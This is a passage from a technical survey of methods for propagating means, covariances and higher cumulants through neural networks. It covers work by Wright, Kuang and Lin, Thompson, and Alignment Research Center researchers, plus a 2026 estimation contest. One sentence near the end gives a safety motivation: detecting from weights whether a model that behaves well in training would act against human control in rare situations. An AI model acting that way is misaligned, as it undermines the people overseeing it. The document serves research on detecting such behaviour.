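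The covariance does matter for speed, because the network reads out its answer by counting spikes over a time window, and the variance of the measured firing rate is inversely proportional to the window's length. On MNIST, the spiking network reached a 98.0% chance of a correct answer after 6.6 ms on average, with about 300 spikes in the hidden layer. Qi and colleagues also ran the network on Loihi, an Intel chip for spiking neurons, where rounding the weights to nine bits reduced the accuracy slightly.

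Memory limits the size of these networks because every layer has to store its full covariance matrix. Qi and colleagues have no version for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, because there is no efficient code for passing a covariance through a convolution. *Uncertainty Quantification in Working Memory via Moment Neural Networks* (2024) uses the spiking version with recurrent connections. In that network, the circuit itself produces the covariance of the inputs, so the calculation has to track the mean and covariance together over time.

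## Passing means, covariances and higher cumulants through deep networks

A static network runs each layer once, so moment closure needs only one pass from input to output, with no search for a steady state. This layer-by-layer closure is *moment propagation*:

1. Start with the mean μ and covariance C of the input.
2. Compute the mean Wμ + b and the covariance WCWᵀ of the next layer's weighted sums.
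3. Treat the weighted sums as jointly Gaussian, and compute the mean and covariance of the activation outputs.
4. Take these as the new μ and C, and repeat from step 2 until the output.

Step 2 is always exact, but step 3 is exact only in the first layer, and only for a Gaussian input. In later layers, step 3 is usually justified by the central limit theorem, as in Gaussian closure. With n units per layer, step 2 takes on the order of n³ operations and step 3 on the order of n². The existing methods differ mainly in how they compute the covariances between units in step 3.

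### The covariance series

Wright and colleagues derived a series for these covariances that works for many activation functions. Let m be the mean output of a unit with a Gaussian input, and let m⁽ᵏ⁾ be its k-th derivative with respect to the mean input, with the input variance held fixed. If Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the inputs of units i and j, then

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σₖ (1/k!) mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ mⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ Cᵢⱼᵏ,  k = 1, 2, 3, …

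This is a Taylor series around Cᵢⱼ = 0. For jointly Gaussian inputs uᵢ and uⱼ, the derivative of E[h(uᵢ)h(uⱼ)] with respect to Cᵢⱼ is E[h′(uᵢ)h′(uⱼ)]. Differentiating k times gives E[h⁽ᵏ⁾(uᵢ)h⁽ᵏ⁾(uⱼ)]. At Cᵢⱼ = 0 the inputs are independent, so this average splits into two factors, each of which is m⁽ᵏ⁾.

For a ReLU, m′ is Φ(μ/σ) and m″ is φ(μ/σ)/σ, and the higher derivatives follow from φ. The first term of the series is the linear response that moment activations use. Wright and colleagues measured the error for two ReLUs with unit input variances, a correlation of 0.5 and mean inputs between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for a 2019 ReLU approximation used in deterministic variational inference (DVI).

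The ReLU example, y = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1), is harder because its two first-layer inputs have a correlation of −1. The table shows the result of moment propagation with different covariances between the two first-layer outputs:

| Covariance used | Its value | Mean of y | Variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (units treated as independent) | 0 | 0.238 | 0.170 |
| One term of the series | −0.2500 | 0.088 | 0.032 |
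| Two terms | −0.1704 | 0.146 | 0.074 |
| Exact covariance | −0.1592 | 0.153 | 0.080 |
| True output statistics | | 0.1666 | 0.1229 |

With the exact covariance, the mean is 8% too low and the variance 35% too low. The remaining error comes entirely from assuming that the second layer's weighted sum is Gaussian. The true sum is |x| − 1, which has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

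### Tests on random and trained networks

Wright and colleagues compared moment propagation with sampling on random ReLU networks with 100 inputs and layers of 100 units, on random convolutional networks, and on a convolutional network trained to classify handwritten digits. For each kind of network, they ran 200 cases with random Gaussian input noise and 75,000 samples per case. The table shows the average ratio of the sampled output variance to the predicted one. PL-DNN is an older method that simplifies the network itself.

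| Network | Moment propagation | PL-DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 4 layers | 1.010 | 1.155 |
| Random, 8 layers | 1.016 | 1.067 |
| Random convolutional, 4 layers | 1.007 | 1.222 |
| Random convolutional, 8 layers | 1.009 | 1.184 |
| Trained digit classifier, ten outputs | 1.001 to 1.009 | 1.38 to 1.73 |

The average ratio for the means was between 0.999 and 1.001 in every network. With 75,000 samples, the variance estimate has a sampling error of about 0.5%, which explains much of the spread between individual cases. Averaging over 200 cases reduces this error to about 0.04%, so moment propagation's underestimate of the variance, though less than 2%, is too large to be sampling error. The Gaussian assumption suits these networks far better than the ReLU example because each unit sums many inputs.

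Wright and colleagues also used the series to train networks with random weights on nine regression data sets. The more accurate covariances improved the results only modestly, and not on every data set. Kuang and Lin argue that such end-to-end tests are a poor measure of a formula's accuracy, because training can produce weights that compensate for the formula's errors. They instead trained their networks by sampling and compared each formula with sampled predictions from the same weights. On the two regression data sets reported in their main text, the series became more accurate with each added term, up to five, and exact covariances were more accurate still.

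### Exact matching for residual layers

Kuang and Lin replace the series with closed formulas. Their formula for two ReLUs contains the same two-dimensional Gaussian probabilities as Thompson and McCrory's. Kuang and Lin also cover the step function, the sine, Φ and GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU defined as xΦ(x). They derive the ReLU formula as a limit of the GELU one, since GELU(λx)/λ approaches ReLU(x) as λ grows.

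They also treat *residual* layers, which add a linear copy of their input to the output of the nonlinear units:

z = h(Wx + b) + Vx + d.

The covariance of z then includes the covariance between the nonlinear part and the linear part. As in Gaussian closure, this is the average slope of h times the covariance between the weighted sum and the linear part. For z = ReLU(x) + x with x standard normal, the two parts have variances of 0.3408 and 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The variance of z is therefore 0.3408 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.3408, but leaving out the covariance would give 1.3408. The method does not apply to softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and therefore not to the attention layers of language models.

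For smooth activation functions with bounded derivatives, Kuang and Lin proved that the error of moment matching shrinks as the fourth power of the input's standard deviation, for any number of layers. Halving the noise divides this error by about 16, whereas it divides the error of linearisation by about four. The error shrinks this fast because the third cumulant of a smooth function of a Gaussian is proportional to the fourth power of the standard deviation. The theorem does not cover ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero.

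Kuang and Lin also tested two versions of the *unscented transform* on their 36 deep networks. This method runs the network at a few chosen inputs and takes a weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. For large input noise, the transform's median Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true Gaussian was 33 times that of moment matching for one version and about 2,000 times for the other. The method can fail completely if the inputs are badly chosen. For example, the network sin(πx/a) outputs zero at −a, 0 and a, so the estimated variance from those inputs is zero.

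Moment matching can fail too. In Kuang and Lin's counterexample, the first layer outputs 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the second layer outputs a number A whenever its input exceeds 3 and zero otherwise. The true output is always zero. But the first layer's output has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. Moment matching therefore gives an output mean of 0.023A and a standard deviation of 0.149A, errors that grow without bound as A increases.

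### Errors over several layers and in the tails

Each layer after the first adds an error from the Gaussian assumption and passes on the errors of earlier layers. In Wright and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of layers increased the underestimate of the variance only from 1.0% to 1.6%. But Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, describe DVI's output distribution as significantly distorted after five layers and note that DVI gives competitive results only with one or two. DVI's covariance formula is less accurate than Wright and colleagues', and Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues consider the whole distribution, not just the variance.

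The Gaussian assumption can be poor even with a single random layer. Thompson and colleagues trained networks with one layer of random weights and compared the predicted output distribution with a sampled one. At a width of 128 units, the total variation distance between the two averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and was 0.064 for the worst input. The predicted means were correct, but the tails were too light. On French motor insurance data, DVI put the probability that a high-risk driver makes a claim above 80,000 euros about 10⁸ times too low. Sampling did no better with 1,000 runs, and agreed with the exact answer only after 10¹¹ runs.

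Their exact method tracks the characteristic function E[e^(itz)] of each unit's output z. In a layer with a fixed input and independent random weights, the units are independent, so the characteristic function of their weighted sum is a product over the units and the method needs no Gaussian assumption. In a deeper network with random inputs, the units depend on each other, which the method cannot yet handle.

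### Adding the third cumulant

One can correct the Gaussian assumption using higher cumulants. Let u be a unit's input, with mean μ, variance σ² and cumulants κ₃, κ₄ and so on. Expand the activation function h in the *Hermite polynomials* of t = (u − μ)/σ, which begin 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t. Under a standard normal distribution, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero, and as a result the coefficient of the k-th one is m⁽ᵏ⁾σᵏ/k!, with the same derivatives as in the covariance series. Averaging over the true distribution of u gives

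E[h(u)] = m + m⁽³⁾κ₃/3! + m⁽⁴⁾κ₄/4! + m⁽⁵⁾κ₅/5! + m⁽⁶⁾(κ₆ + 10κ₃²)/6! + …

The first and second derivatives do not appear, because the Gaussian used for m already has the right mean and variance.

In the ReLU example, the third cumulants of the first-layer outputs are 0.3265 for each unit alone and −0.0725 for each mixed combination. The weighted sum then has κ₃ = 2 × 0.3265 − 6 × 0.0725 = 0.218. With m⁽³⁾ = 0.348, the correction to the mean is 0.348 × 0.218/6 = 0.0126, which raises the estimate from 0.1528 to 0.1655, compared with the exact 0.1666. Replacing h with h² in the same formula gives the average of y², and hence a variance of 0.121, compared with the exact 0.1229.

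By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, no distribution has a third cumulant of 0.218 and no higher ones. The formula does not need such a distribution. It uses κ₃ as a true fact about the actual distribution of u and leaves out later terms, so the estimate is good whenever the omitted terms add up to something small. One can also write the corrected mean as an average of h over the function

φ(t) [1 + κ₃(t³ − 3t)/(6σ³)],

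which is negative for t below −2.36 and therefore not a probability density. Here the negative part does no harm, since the ReLU is zero there.

Adding higher-order terms does not always improve the estimate. In the ReLU example, κ₄ is 0.115, and including its term lowers the estimate of the mean to 0.158. The κ₃² term is just as large and brings the estimate back up to 0.1655. Deciding where to stop therefore requires knowing which terms are of similar size.

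### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, developed this idea into an algorithm for wide networks with random weights. Their networks have n inputs, n outputs and n units in every hidden layer. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normals.

A weighted sum with many small random weights is nearly Gaussian, so the higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. For the weighted sums in a layer of width n, the square of a typical cumulant of order r is proportional to n^(1−r), or to n^(2−r) if every unit in the cumulant appears an even number of times, as in a variance. At a width of 256, covariances between different units are on the order of 1/16 and third cumulants are on the order of 1/256.

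*Cumulant propagation* tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order K through the network. At each weight matrix, it multiplies the cumulants of order k by k copies of W. At each activation function, it computes the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs by a sum over *diagrams*. For the joint cumulant of several units, a diagram and its contribution work as follows:

1. Draw a group of points for each unit. A group of k points contributes the factor m⁽ᵏ⁾/k! for that unit.
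2. Split all the points into blocks. Each block contributes the joint cumulant of the units whose points it contains, counting a unit twice if two of its points are in the block.
3. Leave out any diagram that falls apart into separate pieces. Also leave out any diagram with a block of one or two points from a single group, because m already accounts for each unit's mean and variance.
4. Multiply the factors in each remaining diagram, and add up the results.

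For a single unit, this gives the formula for E[h(u)] above. For two units with Gaussian inputs, the only diagrams left pair each point of one unit with a point of the other. There are k! such pairings, which cancel one of the two factors 1/k!, and the sum is the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. If the inputs are not Gaussian, the first new terms are

½ mᵢ⁽²⁾mⱼ⁽¹⁾ κ(uᵢ, uᵢ, uⱼ) + ½ mᵢ⁽¹⁾mⱼ⁽²⁾ κ(uᵢ, uⱼ, uⱼ).

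The sum has infinitely many diagrams, so the algorithm keeps only the largest. This works for distinct units, because each extra block brings in another small cumulant, but it fails for repeated units. For example, the variance of a ReLU's output is a sum of powers of its input variance, and the input variance does not shrink with width. For a unit at threshold with unit input variance, the first term gives 0.25 at any width, while the true output variance is 0.3408.

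Wu and colleagues therefore compute the averages of powers of h directly. For a variance, they find E[h²] by a one-dimensional integral and subtract E[h]². They call the resulting quantities *power cumulants*. For odd K, they also track one number that summarises the next order. At K = 1 this is the sum of the variances, without which the algorithm would have no measure of how much the inputs vary. When Wu and colleagues removed both refinements, the error no longer decreased with width.

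At K = 2, the algorithm computes variances exactly and uses only the first term of the series for covariances. On the ReLU example, this gives an inaccurate mean of 0.088. In a wide random network the missing terms are tiny, and Wu and colleagues estimate that using Kuang and Lin's exact covariances would hardly reduce the error.

### Running time

The cumulants of order K form an array of nᴷ numbers. For K = 4 and n = 256, that is 4.3 billion entries, and multiplying them by the weights takes a number of operations proportional to nᴷ⁺¹. Wu and colleagues found that, for K of 3 or more, the array can be written as products of smaller arrays with nᴷ⁻¹ entries, and that every step preserves this form. This *factorised* version gives the same result with a number of operations proportional to nᴷ. The saving is smaller in deeper networks, because the factorised version's work grows with the square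 of the number of layers.

For cumulant propagation, the mean squared error of the estimated output mean, averaged over random weights, is provably at most proportional to n⁻ᴷ. To reach a mean squared error of n⁻³, sampling takes about n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ in total, while cumulant propagation with K = 3 takes about n⁴, or n³ in factorised form. The saving guaranteed for every error target is smaller, because K must be a whole number and a target slightly below n⁻² already requires K = 3. In the worst case, the basic version takes as many operations as sampling, up to a constant factor, and the factorised version takes n times fewer if the target is n⁻² or smaller.

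The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights. It also assumes that the target error does not shrink faster than every power of n. Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other activation functions, including the ReLU, but have not proved this.

### Comparison with sampling

The experiments did use ReLUs. Wu and colleagues tested widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting. They took the average of 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion, as the true mean output. For the same number of operations, the best versions compared with sampling as follows at width 256:

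| Hidden layers | Mean squared error of the best versions |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller than sampling |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Smaller at low orders, but larger at K = 4 |

For large widths n, the error decreased in proportion to n⁻ᴷ, as predicted. In narrow networks, a higher K could increase the error. Results for GELU and tanh networks were similar.

The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth, while the error of sampling does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly follow this. At K = 4, going from 4 to 8 layers should multiply the error by 16 and the number of operations by 4. Each sample also takes about twice as many operations in the deeper network, so the method's advantage over sampling should shrink about 32-fold, enough to explain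 why it does worse than sampling at 8 layers.

The comparison counts operations, not running time, and leaves out redundant operations that a better program would avoid. When measured by running time, the algorithms still outperformed sampling on networks with two hidden layers but often did worse on deeper ones. Wu and colleagues report errors only for the mean, although the algorithm also computes an output covariance when K is 2 or more.

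### Rare events and training

The advantage over sampling is largest for small probabilities, which depend strongly on the higher cumulants. In the ReLU example, y exceeds 2 with probability 0.0027. A Gaussian with the mean and variance of the second layer's input gives 0.00013, about 20 times too low. Adding the third-cumulant term gives 0.0012.

Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in networks of width 256 with a function that is 1 above 3 and 0 below. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling, using about the same number of operations for each, enough for 5,695 sampling runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around two in a million, about 100 times smaller than that threshold, and remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities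 were almost 10,000 times smaller. Estimating the mean, variance and third cumulant by sampling, and using the Hermite expansion only for the last step, was less accurate. Fitting a Gaussian to the samples was worse still.

The Alignment Research Center hopes that such estimates will one day show, from the weights alone, whether a model that behaves well on every training input would act against human control in rare situations. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes random networks as the starting point, because every network has random weights before training.

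The estimates are also differentiable, so one can train a network with them. Wu and colleagues trained a student network with hidden layers of 8 units to imitate a random teacher with layers of 16. They treated the two as one large network with a shared input and computed its output mean and covariance at K = 2. The average squared difference between an output A of the teacher and an output B of the student is then

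(E[A] − E[B])² + Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B).

After 256 training steps, this worked well, though slightly worse than ordinary training on random batches of 36 inputs, which used about as many operations per step. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because cumulant propagation makes a similar error at each step, while the random errors in ordinary training partly cancel, and because the student's weights are no longer random once training has begun.

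### Deeper networks and trained weights

The Alignment Research Center considers the method far from optimal, and in May 2026 it opened a contest to improve it. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offered at least $100,000 in prizes and allowed any method, including sampling. The first phase used random networks with 32 hidden layers of 256 units. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods tried, reports that moment and cumulant closures were no longer competitive at that depth. Another participant's *Phase 1 write-up* discusses the extra calibration needed to keep moment propagation stable over 32 layers.

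According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used 16 layers of 1,024 units and closed on 17 October 2026. This reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture about depth is right, the error at K = 3 should be about 500 times smaller than in the first phase. At least one participant built a second-phase entry on third-order cumulant propagation.

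Both phases used random weights, and a wide network with other weights can be as difficult as a narrow one. For example, if half of a very wide first layer computes ReLU(x), the other half computes ReLU(−x), and the second layer averages each half, the network computes the ReLU example. At any width, the third cumulant of the second layer's input is 0.218, and Gaussian moment propagation gives a mean of 0.153. Training can produce groups of units that work together in this way, and the Alignment Research Center expects particular higher cumulants to matter much more in trained networks. It proposes updating a record of the important ones at every training step but has not yet produced an algorithm that does this.

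The input distribution must also be known, but for natural images we have only examples. In 2022, Fischer and others trained small digit classifiers on the mean and covariance of each image class, and kept only means and covariances inside the network. Wu and colleagues cite this work as a close precursor to their own.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of third- or fourth-order cumulant propagation on a trained network. Wright and colleagues came closest with a trained digit classifier, but they tested only means and variances under a Gaussian assumption.
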